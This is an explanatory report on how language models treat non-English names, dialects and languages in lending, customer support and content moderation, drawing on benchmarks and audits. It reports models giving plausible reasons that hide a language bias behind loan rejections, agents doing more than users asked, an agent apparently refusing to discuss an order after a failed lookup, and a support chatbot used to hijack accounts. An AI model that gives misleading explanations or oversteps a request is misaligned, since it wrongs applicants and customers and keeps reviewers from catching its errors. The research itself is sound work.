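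Without CRIT, the models flagged non-English names in their usual spelling 74.0% of the time on average. Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi flagged every Arabic, Hindi and Chinese name written in the original script. This flagging is origin bias because only the name changed.

GPT-5.5 flagged 70% of the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in their original scripts, but none of the same names in Latin letters. It also flagged no Spanish or French names, so it was apparently reacting to the script. Claude flagged all the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in both forms. Across the seven models, transliteration cut the flag rate from 93% to 43% for Arabic names, but only from 91% to 77% for Chinese names.

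American bank statements normally print names in Latin letters, so 52.9% is probably more relevant to an American lender than 92.4%. The 92.4% figure matters more in markets where banks print names in Arabic or Chinese script. But a sensible model in those markets should treat such a name as a sign of a local payment, and MortarBench does not test whether models do so.

Using a model from the applicant's region may not solve the problem. DeepSeek and Kimi come from Chinese companies, and both flagged all ten Chinese names in both scripts. Their developers presumably trained them on a lot of Chinese text, so unfamiliarity with the names is an unlikely explanation. The models may have learned to expect English names in an American bank statement.

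The gap was even larger for company names. When ten invented names were translated into each language, the models flagged the non-English versions 64.9 percentage points more often than the English ones. An importer who deals with suppliers in her own community could therefore receive several flags on one statement.

### Hawala, huikuan and other ways to send money

Toles and colleagues also tested whether the payment service changes a model's answer. They took questions unrelated to foreign money and added a deposit that named either an American service, such as PayPal or Venmo, or one used mainly elsewhere, such as M-Pesa or Alipay. On average, the models included the non-American services in their answers only 2.8 points more often.

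The results varied more for informal transfer systems such as hawala. In a hawala transfer, a customer gives cash to a broker in one city, and a partner broker pays the recipient in another. The brokers settle the debt later. Criminals sometimes use such systems, but so do many low-paid migrant workers. Gemini included deposits with these names 23.2 points more often than deposits with the names of non-American electronic services, while Claude included them 7.1 points less often.

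This part of the study is small. The reported percentages are all multiples of one-seventh, so changing a single answer would shift the rate for one service by 14 points. The category is also loosely defined, since it includes *huikuan*, an ordinary Chinese word for sending money that also covers bank transfers. The test gives some reason to check how a model treats informal transfers, but it doesn't establish a general bias against them.

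### Errors that repeat

Asking a model again may not correct a mistake. MortarBench has two sets of documents for each question with a given answer, so Toles and colleagues could check whether an error on the first set made an error on the second more likely. They divided one probability by the other:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong})}{P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first right})}$$

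Gemini got the second version wrong 76.0% of the time when it had gotten the first wrong, but only 7.1% of the time when it had gotten the first right. That is a ratio of 10.7, where 1 would mean the errors were independent. The other models' ratios ranged from 3.0 to 6.8.

Toles and colleagues conclude that most errors come from false beliefs in the model rather than from chance. Some clearly do. Gemini, for example, sometimes treated all wire transfers as international. But the ratio would also be high if some questions were so hard that the model's answers were mostly guesses. In both cases, an applicant who submits next month's statement has a good chance of encountering the same mistake.

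### What the confidence method corrects

CRIT prompts the model to list every transaction that might be relevant, state any assumptions needed to include each one, and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The software then drops everything rated below 5. Calling a deposit foreign because the sender is named Fatima requires an assumption, so that deposit should be dropped.

On average, CRIT reduced the gap between English and non-English personal names from 58.3 to 33.1 points. The remaining gap comes entirely from names in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese script (see table). Claude's flags on non-English personal names in Latin letters fell to zero, but its gap stayed at 58 points because its flags on English names also fell to zero. For company names, the gap widened from 70 to 78 points for Claude and from 64 to 84 for Kimi.

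The method also raised Gemini's overall score from 80.8 to 83.6 and helped five other models, but lowered DeepSeek's from 80.7 to 77.8. It also makes models miss more transactions that belong in the answer. GPT-5.5 left one out on 7.7% of list questions with CRIT, compared with 1.3% without it. A lender with a legal duty to trace foreign money would need to know how many truly foreign deposits CRIT drops, which the name test doesn't measure.

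Part of the improvement may also come simply from having the models write out their reasoning, which CRIT requires and the standard instructions prohibited. A lender could try that change on its own first.

### From a flag to a refusal

MortarBench measures flags, not refusals. Suppose a buyer in Chicago needs $38,000 for a down payment and fees. Her accounts hold $41,000, including $6,000 from her brother Zhang Wei, who lives across town. The model flags his transfer as possibly foreign in the summary that the loan officer reads.

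The officer might see the brother's address in the file and dismiss the flag within a minute, or she might ask for a letter and his bank statements. If those take two weeks to arrive, the seller may accept another offer. If the lender doesn't count the $6,000 until someone explains it, the buyer has $35,000 and is $3,000 short. The lender would then refuse her for insufficient funds, and its records might not mention her brother's name.

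How often this happens is unknown, because the study did not follow any flag to a decision. It also covers only American mortgages, with ten names per language. Human review should catch many false flags, but Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that people who check a model's work can get bored and stop checking carefully. An officer who sees false flags every day may start to ignore them all, which would protect the buyer but defeat the purpose of the tool.

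If the marketplace's model leaves unexplained deposits out of a trader's sales, her score drops and the system refuses her loan. With no loan officer involved, nobody would ask her for a letter explaining the deposits.

### Mistakes in English

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied models that make the decision themselves, looking for factors that change a model's decision but that the model does not give as a reason. One language model suggested factors that might matter, such as gender, religion or tone, and another wrote two versions of each application meant to differ only in that factor. Seven models then approved or rejected both versions of up to 2,500 synthetic applications.

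One of these comparisons used two versions of a loan application with the same finances, one in flawless English and the other full of grammatical errors. Flawless English raised the approval rate by 3.5 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B, 4.8 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a 3.5-point gap, 10,000 applicants with poor written English would receive about 350 fewer loans than if their English were flawless.

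Li Wei, a 52-year-old dental hygienist in North Carolina with a credit score of 584, applied for $3,064 to pay legal expenses. Gemma 3 12B rejected the version of her application with language errors, citing the low credit score. It approved the flawless version, which had the same score, citing the small loan and her stable profession. The model's reasoning mentioned language as a factor in only 1.0% of the cases in which errors changed its decision.

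A lender that checks for bias by reading the model's explanations would therefore miss nearly all of these cases, because each explanation is plausible by itself and the bias appears only when someone compares the two versions.

Tone had a similar effect. Formal wording raised approvals by 3.3 points for Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 for Gemma 3 27B. Someone who learned English from friends and television may write correctly but still sound too casual.

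The researchers did not report an English-proficiency effect for GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B or Claude Sonnet 4. These models may still have one, because the method can miss effects smaller than about four points and the researchers did not test every idea on every model. All seven models in the study date from 2025, so a lender would need to repeat the comparison on its current model, which it can do cheaply with old applications.

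The same study also found bias in favour of minority applicants. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants described as belonging to an ethnic minority 6.0 points more often, and QwQ-32B favoured minority-sounding names by 2.2 points. Li Wei's name could help her with one model and her grammar could hurt her with another. The two effects would not cancel out fairly, because they fall on different people.

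Earlier American experiments focused on race and also had mixed results. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) compared Black and white applicants with credit scores from 500 to 850 and found differences in interest rates and approvals. At low scores, the model was more confident about approving Black applicants. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found no significant difference in mortgage approvals between typically Black and typically white names, although its title suggests bias inside the model. These studies used American racial categories, so they don't show how a model would treat Igbo and Hausa names in Nigeria.

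### Income and savings that do not fit the form

A model can also read every word correctly and still judge a borrower by the wrong country's standards. The examples below follow from how lenders' rules work, and it is unknown how often current models make these mistakes.

Many lenders' rules assume a regular salary. PYMNTS's *Agentic Credit Helps Banks Underwrite Uneven Income* (2026) notes that this assumption is wrong for millions of Americans with several uneven sources of income. In markets where most people work for themselves, it is wrong for the typical applicant. Suppose the Lagos trader makes a profit of 250,000 naira in each of November and December and 60,000 in each of the other nine months in her file. Her average is about 95,000 a month. A model given 60 days of statements, as in MortarBench, would estimate her monthly profit at 60,000 in spring and 250,000 at the end of the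 year. Patchy records also make scores less reliable, which changes who passes a shared cutoff.

Rotating savings groups, known in Nigeria as *ajo* or *esusu*, are harder to interpret. Ten traders might each pay in 20,000 naira a week, and each week a different trader takes the 200,000. After ten weeks, each trader's bank statement shows ten small payments and one large deposit. A model could mistake the deposit for income, an undisclosed loan or money of suspicious origin.

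The correct reading of the deposit depends on when the trader collects. If she collects in the second week, she has paid in 40,000 and still owes 160,000, so most of the deposit is in effect a loan. If she collects in the tenth week, she gets back her own savings and owes nothing. A local loan officer would ask which week she collected, and would probably count a long record of punctual payments in her favour. One of MortarBench's sample statements includes a $384.10 deposit labelled "Savings Club", which an American underwriter might question for the same reason.

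A model can overestimate a trader's income when her customers pay by mobile money. If she receives 30,000 shillings in her mobile wallet and later moves the money to her bank, a model that adds up the deposits in both accounts counts 60,000. A model could also underestimate her income by ignoring the wallet, because a wallet statement lists phone numbers and first names where a bank statement would name an employer. MortarBench found that models treated M-Pesa much like PayPal, but this doesn't settle whether they make these errors, since none of its cases required a model to work out a business's income from a wallet.

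The application form may have no place for family support. The Yoruba part of the trader's note might say that her elder brother will repay the loan if she can't. A model may ignore this promise or take it as a sign that she expects trouble repaying. A lender who knows the brother's shop might consider it the best security in the file, though local law determines whether the lender can enforce it. In some places, lenders expect a husband to guarantee a woman's loan, and whether a global system should follow that norm is a separate question.

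Giving the model a rulebook may not be enough. Toles and colleagues let their models search the guide of Fannie Mae, a company that buys American mortgages and sets standards for them. Accuracy stayed the same or fell. They suggest that the guide is mostly about procedure and rarely covers awkward cases, such as whether a monthly payment to a roommate counts as rent. A manual for Lagos would have to cover local cases, such as how savings group transactions appear on a bank statement.

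### American and European law

The main American law on credit discrimination is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It forbids lenders from discriminating based on national origin, race, religion and several other characteristics, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). It covers business loans as well as consumer credit.

In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) narrowed the regulation that implements the Act, removing its long-standing "effects test". The change took effect on July 21. Under the test, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, a lender could violate the regulation without intending to discriminate if a practice had a discriminatory effect that the lender could not justify. NCLC, a consumer law organization, describes such practices as neutral on their face but harmful to a protected group. Fair-housing groups and two other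 companies have sued but did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and the parties are filing written arguments until January 12, 2027.

The change matters for language models because they can be biased without anyone intending it. Marking down applicants for bad grammar is neutral on its face, but it mostly affects people who learned English late. The effects test could cover this kind of practice. A model that reacts to the name Zhang Wei is closer to treating people differently because of national origin, but courts would still have to decide whether the lender intended it. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, which the CFPB's rule does not change.

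Lenders must still tell applicants when they refuse credit. If a lender takes its reason from the model's explanation, it would tell Li Wei that her credit score was too low, even though the model accepted the same score in an application written in better English. Outsiders will also have less data to find such patterns. According to the CFPB's page on *12 CFR Part 1002*, a second rule in May removed prices and reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans.

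The European Union relies more on checks before and during use. According to Leaseurope, a European leasing association, the EU's AI Act treats systems as high-risk if they evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, unless they are used to detect financial fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data and allow for human oversight.

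These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* now lists December 2, 2027 as the start date for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments, in force since July, also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That could help a lender that wants to compare results by ethnicity but does not normally hold such data.

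The high-risk category covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, so the corporate credit memos at DBS and TBC would probably fall outside it. A vendor might argue that a tool for flagging foreign deposits also falls outside it, because the tool detects fraud or only prepares documents for a human decision.

Neither law is likely to cover the Lagos trader, because she borrows in Nigeria from a business operating there. A European version of the marketplace's system would have to meet the Act's requirements by December 2027. Those requirements call for data suited to the place where the system will be used, so the company could meet them for Germany without testing any Nigerian loan files.

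## Customer support, requests and recommendations

In lending, a bank employee usually makes the final decision. In customer support, the model often finds the customer's record, applies the company's policy, changes the order and writes the reply itself. In 2026 tests, the strongest models completed support tasks almost as often in some other languages as in English. Small models did much worse, and even good models failed to find customers whose names didn't fit the records.

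Most of these tests adapt τ-bench, an English benchmark in which a model serves customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company. A second model plays the customer and pursues a written goal. The model being tested has a company policy and tools for reading and changing records, and it generally passes a task if it leaves the records in the correct state.

### Understanding the complaint

The Osaka customer might want a refund but write only that the lid seems to have a small dent and that he is wondering what to do. A model that takes this as a question could explain how to straighten the lid and close the case. The benchmarks don't score such indirect complaints separately, so we don't know how often current models miss them.

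Grammar can also make a customer's request ambiguous. Japanese nouns usually have no plural form, so a customer who ordered two rice cookers and asks to return "rice cooker" could mean one or both. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested models as phone assistants that handle email, calendars and shopping. Linguists who read the records found that missing articles and plurals in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian led to the most serious cases of models doing more than the user had asked. However, the requests were machine-translated from English, and a customer writing in Japanese might have added the word "both".

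The best evidence on dialect comes from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant completed four shopping tasks in English with a support agent built on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 participants.

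The difference between dialects remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The agent may have misread the dialect or responded to it differently, or the two groups may have explained their tasks differently. Differences between countries were smaller and not significant. The rate was 43.7% for young Nigerians and 49.2% for young speakers of Standard American English.

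Customers also mix languages, as the Lagos trader does with English and Yoruba. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) included a simulated caller who speaks "Hinglish", a mixture of Hindi and English. Models completed nearly as many tasks in the Hindi calls as in the English ones, but the results combine this caller with others, so they don't show how well models handled Hinglish alone. They are also weak evidence of how models would handle a mixture with less training text, such as English and Yoruba.

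### Finding the customer's record

A support agent has to identify the customer before it can change an order. If the Osaka customer is called Kimura Tsubasa, with his family name first, a model that enters "Kimura" as the first name and "Tsubasa" as the last won't find his record, and it may then refuse to discuss his order.

Entering customers' names in the wrong order was a major cause of failure in Ray and colleagues' study of 4,500 simulated phone calls in six languages. The callers knew which part of their name was the family name, but the GPT and Gemini voice models often entered the parts in the wrong order. With these models, exact searches for a customer succeeded in 81–85% of English calls, 60–74% of Mandarin calls and 26–56% of Korean calls. Several of the researchers work for Sierra, a company that sells AI support agents.

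Identifying customers by phone number instead of by name and date of birth didn't clearly help. On phone-company tasks in Korean, models completed 35.2% of the cases that used a phone number and 32.0% of those that used a name and date of birth. In Mandarin, they completed fewer of the phone-number cases, 33.6% against 40.8%. The two methods were used on different tasks, so neither comparison is conclusive.

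Customer support can also fail when customers and company records use different scripts. For *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese version of τ-bench with Japanese names, addresses and prices, and compared it with a plain machine translation. In the machine-translated version, searches failed because the database kept customer names in English while customers gave them in katakana, a Japanese script. The tools also expected English inputs although their descriptions were in Japanese. With the model GLM-5.2, faults in the test setup caused 54 of 342 attempts at shop tasks to fail in the machine-translated version, compared with 4 in the adapted version. Yano and colleagues rightly don't blame the model for these failures, but a company that translated its own system this way would have the same problem with real customers.

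Storing names in the local script is not a reliable fix. When Ray and colleagues did this for 30 shop tasks, GPT's completion rate rose from 36.7% to 53.3% in Mandarin but fell from 63.3% to 36.7% in Hindi. Gemini's didn't change in either language. GPT's changes amount to five and eight tasks, so a company would need to test this on its own records.

### Applying the policy

A company that expands into Thailand has to decide how much of its system to translate. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including GPT-5 Mini, in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. The models completed 62% of tasks when everything was in English and 61% when only the conversation was in another language. When the tools, policies and records were also in that language, the rate fell to 51%, and to 45% in Thai.

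The models rarely misread the translated tool descriptions. More often, they left out a required action or broke a policy rule. These results suggest that a company can serve customers in Thai and keep its internal material in English, at least with models like these. Part of the drop may come from the machine translation, although native speakers found serious errors in only 4 of the 1,004 passages they checked.

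An English policy can still contain the wrong rule for the customer's country. The Osaka shop accepts returns for fourteen days, but Japan's Civil Code generally gives buyers a year after discovering a defect to notify the seller. If the dent counts as a defect, the shop's limit may not settle the case, and the customer may not need "a fair exception". In the European Union, customers can return most online purchases within fourteen days without giving a reason, so a model that asks for one is applying a condition that isn't in the law.

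The τ-bench adaptations can't measure this kind of mistake because they keep the same underlying policy in every language. A model could score 100% on the Japanese version without being able to apply any Japanese consumer law.

### Acting and explaining

After a model decides to give a refund, it still has to issue it, and a customer could get a sympathetic reply without the refund. Caciolai and colleagues found that three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, spent a larger share of their actions looking things up and a smaller share making changes when they worked in languages other than English. The shift was only 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points, but most of the extra failures came from taking the wrong number of actions or writing a poor reply. Claude also took fewer steps in the tasks where it did worse than in English, so it may have stopped too early.

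An agent can complete a refund and still sound rude or confusing. Native speakers who reviewed calls from Ray and colleagues' study found missing honorifics in Korean, unsuitable titles in Mandarin, and a mixture of formal and informal address in Portuguese. In Hindi, models often left out *-ji*, a respectful ending added to names. They also used masculine grammar for themselves in 49.5% of Hindi calls, despite having female voices. The prompt hadn't stated the agent's gender, but adding it didn't reliably reduce gender errors.

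The task completion rate doesn't measure these faults. Grok's voice model completed the most tasks, 75.1% on average, but had the lowest score for language quality. A company that chose it for its completion rate alone might annoy customers even when the model solved their problems.

Models sometimes switch to English. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 23 languages on tasks such as food delivery, travel planning and customer service. The models stayed in the right language throughout in 89–99% of attempts in high-resource languages and 82–90% in low-resource ones. In a sample of failures, 91% of switches were to English, often in a remark such as "Let me check the weather now" before the model used a tool. A customer who also reads English may hardly notice this, but one who reads only Khmer could miss an instruction.

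### Passing the case to a person

Suppose the company tells its model to call in an employee when a customer is angry or asks for a manager. The Osaka customer responds to a refusal by writing that it is a pity but can't be helped. The model may record the case as resolved, while a customer who complains loudly about the same dent reaches an employee who can make an exception. The benchmarks' completion rates don't show how often this happens in each language. A safer rule would send every refusal that depends on "a fair exception" to an employee, regardless of how the customer reacts.

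### How far task completion falls outside English

The table also includes *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), for which people and software wrote office tasks separately in each language instead of translating them. Differences are in percentage points.

| Study | Tasks | Comparison | Change in completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yano and colleagues | Support by text | Japanese with English | GPT-5.6 Sol: −9.8 to +5.8; Qwen3.5-4B: −47.5 to −2.4 |
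| Ray and colleagues | Support by phone | Five languages with English | Korean: −14.7; Mandarin: −8.4; others within 3.2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Support by text | Five Asian languages with English | −11 with everything translated |
| Kuang and colleagues | Services, planning and support | Low-resource with high-resource languages | −9.5 to −5.7 |
| Caciolai and colleagues | Phone assistant | Ten languages with English | −18.4 to −8.8 |
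| Ranaldi and colleagues | Office work | Chinese with American English | −19.8 to 0 |

The choice of model matters as much as the language. On shop tasks that Yano and colleagues hadn't needed to repair, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 85.4% in Japanese and 82.5% in English. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, completed 5.0% in Japanese and 52.5% in English. A company that tested the small model only in English would not find out that it fails almost all of these tasks in Japanese.

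Phone support is harder than text support. In Korean, Ray and colleagues' voice systems completed 40.9% of tasks, while two text systems completed 82.0% of the same tasks. The text systems used different models, so speech may not explain the whole difference.

In Caciolai and colleagues' figures, a task counts as complete if any of three attempts succeeds. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between English and the other languages was 9.1 points on this measure, 14.0 points for a single attempt, and 17.5 points when all three attempts had to succeed. A customer normally gets one attempt, so the single-attempt gap is the better guide for support.

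Some of these gaps come from the tests. Caciolai and colleagues attributed about 55% of Claude's gap to the model, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to the software that marked the answers. Ranaldi and colleagues avoided translation, but their Chinese tasks may be harder than their English ones.

Simulated customers are another source of error. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, GPT-4o's success rate moved from 67.0% to 75.9%. In Yano and colleagues' test, another model attributed 36 of GLM-5.2's 63 failures on Japanese shop tasks to the simulated customer. The gaps of five or ten points in the table are therefore rough estimates, but differences as large as Qwen3.5-4B's are hard to explain by errors in the test.

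### The same request in English and Dutch

A model can process a request correctly in two languages and still answer it differently in each. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested this with 70 written requests, including refunds, returns, warranty claims, loans and visas, each with arguments for and against approval. They replaced references specific to the United States, had Claude 3 translate the requests into Dutch, and had a reviewer check the translations. They then varied the applicant's age, gender and background and measured the probability that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o would answer "yes".

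| Model | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 81.4% |

These are average probabilities when the request stated the applicant's background and gender. When only a name suggested them, the results were almost the same.

GPT-3.5 was therefore far more likely to approve requests in Dutch. The study doesn't establish why. The model may have weighed the arguments differently, or it may just have been more likely to write *Ja* than "Yes" when it had to answer in one word, but either cause would have the same effect on a customer.

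The difference almost disappeared with GPT-4o, but a model can have the same average in two languages and still decide individual requests differently. For example, if it approves refund A only in English and refund B only in Dutch, its approval rate is the same in both languages. Both models are now old, and a company would need to compare its current model's answers to each request across languages.

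Huijzer and Chen also found that both models favoured women, younger people and applicants described as African American, and that the patterns were broadly similar in the two languages. When the models summarized the requests instead of deciding them, the researchers found very little bias.

### Recommendations that favour the user's language

Support agents also recommend things, such as a replacement for an out-of-stock rice cooker. *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether the language of a question changes which options a model prefers. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to advise people on universities, cities to move to and places to visit. All three versions date from 2024 and are now old.

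Each prompt listed three options, and the model scored each out of 10. The researchers kept the other two options the same while they changed the one under study, and repeated the questions in English, Japanese, Chinese, French, German and Korean. For universities, they measured the preference for a country $c$ as

$$\mathrm{MD}(c) = \mu_{\text{local}}(c) - \mu_{\text{all}}(c)$$

where $\mu_{\text{local}}$ is the average score for that country's universities in its own language and $\mu_{\text{all}}$ is the average across all six languages.

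| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| China | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Japan | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| South Korea | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Germany | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| France | 0.49 | 0.26 | −0.01 |

The gap in the title's example, in which GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University 7 in English and 10 in Chinese, is much larger than the average effect. The formula slightly understates the preference because the overall average includes the local language. If all six languages count equally, GPT-4 Turbo's 0.52 for China means that it scored Chinese universities about 0.62 points higher in Chinese than in the other five languages on average.

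The local preference remained when Liu and colleagues subtracted each language's average score, in case models score everything higher in some languages. The figures above come from prompts that asked for an analysis of each option. Without the analysis, GPT-4 Turbo's preference rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for Japan and fell from 0.33 to 0.09 for South Korea, so asking for an analysis doesn't reliably remove the preference.

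Some of this preference may be good advice. A student who writes in Chinese probably speaks it well and may find it easier to study in Beijing. A shopper's language is a weaker reason to recommend one rice cooker over another. If the marketplace's model scores Korean sellers half a point higher whenever a shopper writes in Korean, it will change the order of products with close scores, and sellers elsewhere will lose sales for reasons unrelated to price or quality. It is not known whether current models do this with products.

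### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026 Meta began a global rollout of an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram, wherever its Meta AI service was available. According to Meta (2026), the assistant answers questions about accounts and features, typically in less than five seconds. On Facebook it can also report a scam, change privacy or profile settings, reset a password, or explain why Meta removed a post and how to appeal. Meta planned to add these actions on Instagram later. Help for people locked out of their accounts started with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

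Meta announced the assistant for support topics in every language available on Facebook and Instagram. People still play a key part in the most serious decisions, such as decisions on appeals against disabled accounts.

The announcement contains very little about quality. Meta reports that most people who gave feedback had a positive experience, but doesn't give a percentage, results by language or the share of cases solved correctly. People who give feedback may also differ from those who don't. For example, someone who couldn't understand the assistant's reply may have left without rating it.

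In June 2026 Meta disclosed that attackers had used its AI support chatbot to take over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*). An assistant that acts on accounts has to confirm who is asking, and Ray and colleagues found that this step fails more often in Korean and Mandarin than in English. Loosening the strict name matching that locks out real customers could also let in impostors.

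The independent studies all used simulated customers or recruited volunteers, so it remains unknown how often a live support system correctly resolves real cases in Korean, Hindi or Yoruba. Meta could publish how often users in each language contact it again about the same problem, a measure that would also include people who never rate the assistant.

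## Content moderation

In 2026, Meta began moving much of its content review from people to language models. Meta reports that the models make fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers, but employees complain that the models misjudge posts that depend on context, especially outside English. Both may be right, because Meta's figures combine all languages, and the models could still do worse in some of them. The older system also made many mistakes outside English, so the models could make many there too and still be an improvement.

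### Keyword lists, classifiers and reviewers

The older system has three parts. A keyword list blocks or hides any post that contains a listed term. A classifier, a program trained on posts that people have labelled, estimates the probability that a new post breaks a rule, and the platform acts if it is above a cutoff. People review posts that users report or that the classifier can't settle. Many of these reviewers work for outside companies such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

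Blocking a keyword affects every use of it, whatever the meaning. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, an outsourced worker for Meta added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. The worker had taken terms from a US Treasury list that named the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. BSR, a consultancy Meta hired to review its conduct during the crisis, described the error in 2022. Meta's own specialists now have to approve new keywords, and Meta (2023) reported no comparable error since that change.

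Classifiers need labelled examples, which are scarce in most languages. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, explains how companies tried to get around this by training a single model on text in about a hundred languages, hoping that what it learned from English would carry over to the rest. Meta used such a model to look for harmful content in over 100 languages. But the amount of training text varied greatly between languages. Google's mBERT, a similar model, had 15.5 gigabytes of English and as little as 10 megabytes of Yoruba.

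Nicholas and Bhatia found four weaknesses in these models. Developers often filled gaps in the data with machine translations, which contained mistakes and words that native speakers don't use. The models could not work equally well in every language. They also missed local context. For example, a model might associate "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word for dove, *uso*, can be an insult. Developers also had trouble finding out why a model failed. In some languages, such models detected hate speech no better than random guessing.

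The classifiers in that report were much smaller than today's language models and could not follow written instructions, so their failures are weak evidence about the systems Meta is deploying now.

Human review had language problems too. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts who build tools to detect harmful content, mainly in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. One worked for a company that had Kenyan moderators label posts in Swahili dialects they didn't understand. A classifier trained on those labels would learn the moderators' mistakes. Another recalled that a social media company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring. Even an Arabic speaker can miss meaning in another dialect, and a moderator from Cairo might well miss the joke in the Casablanca comment.

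### Removing too much and too little

A platform over-removes when it takes down harmless posts and under-removes when it leaves up posts that break its rules. The experts gave examples of both.

An Arabic specialist at Meta explained that Western media use phrases such as *Allahu Akbar* ("God is great") mostly in reports about terrorism. People also say these phrases in moments of everyday joy and sorrow, but a model trained on such reports learns to associate them with terrorism, and the platform then removes harmless posts.

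A professor in Tanzania described how hate speech can escape detection. Around the 2007 Kenyan election, people spread ethnic hatred with the word *madoadoa* ("spots"). By the 2022 election they had switched to *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), from a popular song. A keyword filter still set to catch *madoadoa* would miss the new term and might flag a farmer's ad for a spotted goat.

Some of the experts' examples involve software that language models don't need. Many classifiers first reduce each word to its root, and in Tamil this step turned a word for "nipples", common in sexual harassment, into one for "sprout". But language detection tools also often mistook other languages written in Latin letters for English, so the system could still send the Casablanca comment to an English-speaking reviewer. Some experts had also seen large language models misclassify posts that mix languages.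 Interviews like these can explain how errors happen but can't establish how often.

The two kinds of error need separate measures. Let $R_h$ be the number of harmless posts that a platform removes, $R_v$ the number of violating posts it removes, and $K_v$ the number of violating posts it keeps up:

$$\text{wrong removals} = \frac{R_h}{R_h + R_v} \qquad \text{missed violations} = \frac{K_v}{K_v + R_v}$$

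Suppose a platform removes 1,000 comments in Moroccan Arabic in a week, 300 of them harmless, and leaves up another 700 that break its rules. Then 30% of its removals are wrong, and it misses 50% of violations. Lowering the cutoff for removal would catch more violations but also remove more harmless comments. Only a more accurate system can reduce both errors at once. People who write in one language can therefore be right to complain about both censorship and neglect.

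### Arabic and Hebrew at Meta

In 2021 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its content decisions, asked for an independent check on whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. BSR carried out the check, which covered only the crisis of May 2021. It found that Meta wrongly removed some content and left up some violating content in both languages, but wrongly removed more in Arabic, relative to the number of speakers in Israel and Palestine, and left up more violating content in Hebrew.

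Part of the reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software flagged far more Arabic posts. Its rules on terrorist organizations, which reflect legal obligations, had the same effect. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. BSR suggested two other possible causes of the wrong removals in Arabic that Meta should investigate. The classifier may have made more errors in Palestinian Arabic, and posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect.

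A mistaken removal could put a strike on the user's account. The strike made later posts less visible and stayed in place unless the user appealed.

BSR saw Meta's internal data, but nobody knew how much violating content each country had, so BSR had no correct removal rate to compare with. BSR also judged the data too weak to publish in detail. The review is good evidence for the direction of the difference but not for its size.

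Meta had a Hebrew classifier by September 2022. According to Meta (2025), in November 2024 it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but has given no before-and-after figures. It also dropped a proposal to track attacks on particular groups, such as antisemitic and Islamophobic posts, because of limited resources.

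The dispute continued after Meta introduced the Hebrew classifier. Paul (2024) reported in *Israel/OPT* that internal documents showed a measure of "policy precision" for Arabic but none for Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several other ways to check accuracy in Hebrew, including review by Hebrew speakers. In ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), twelve civil society groups complained that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine and too little hostile speech in Hebrew.

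A platform can also treat two places differently just by setting different cutoffs for hiding comments. According to a 2023 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, Meta normally hid a comment if its software was at least 80% certain that the comment was hateful. After Hamas's attack on October 7, 2023, Meta lowered the cutoff to 40% in much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. If the software's certainty scores were accurate, three out of four comments that scored exactly 25% were not hateful.

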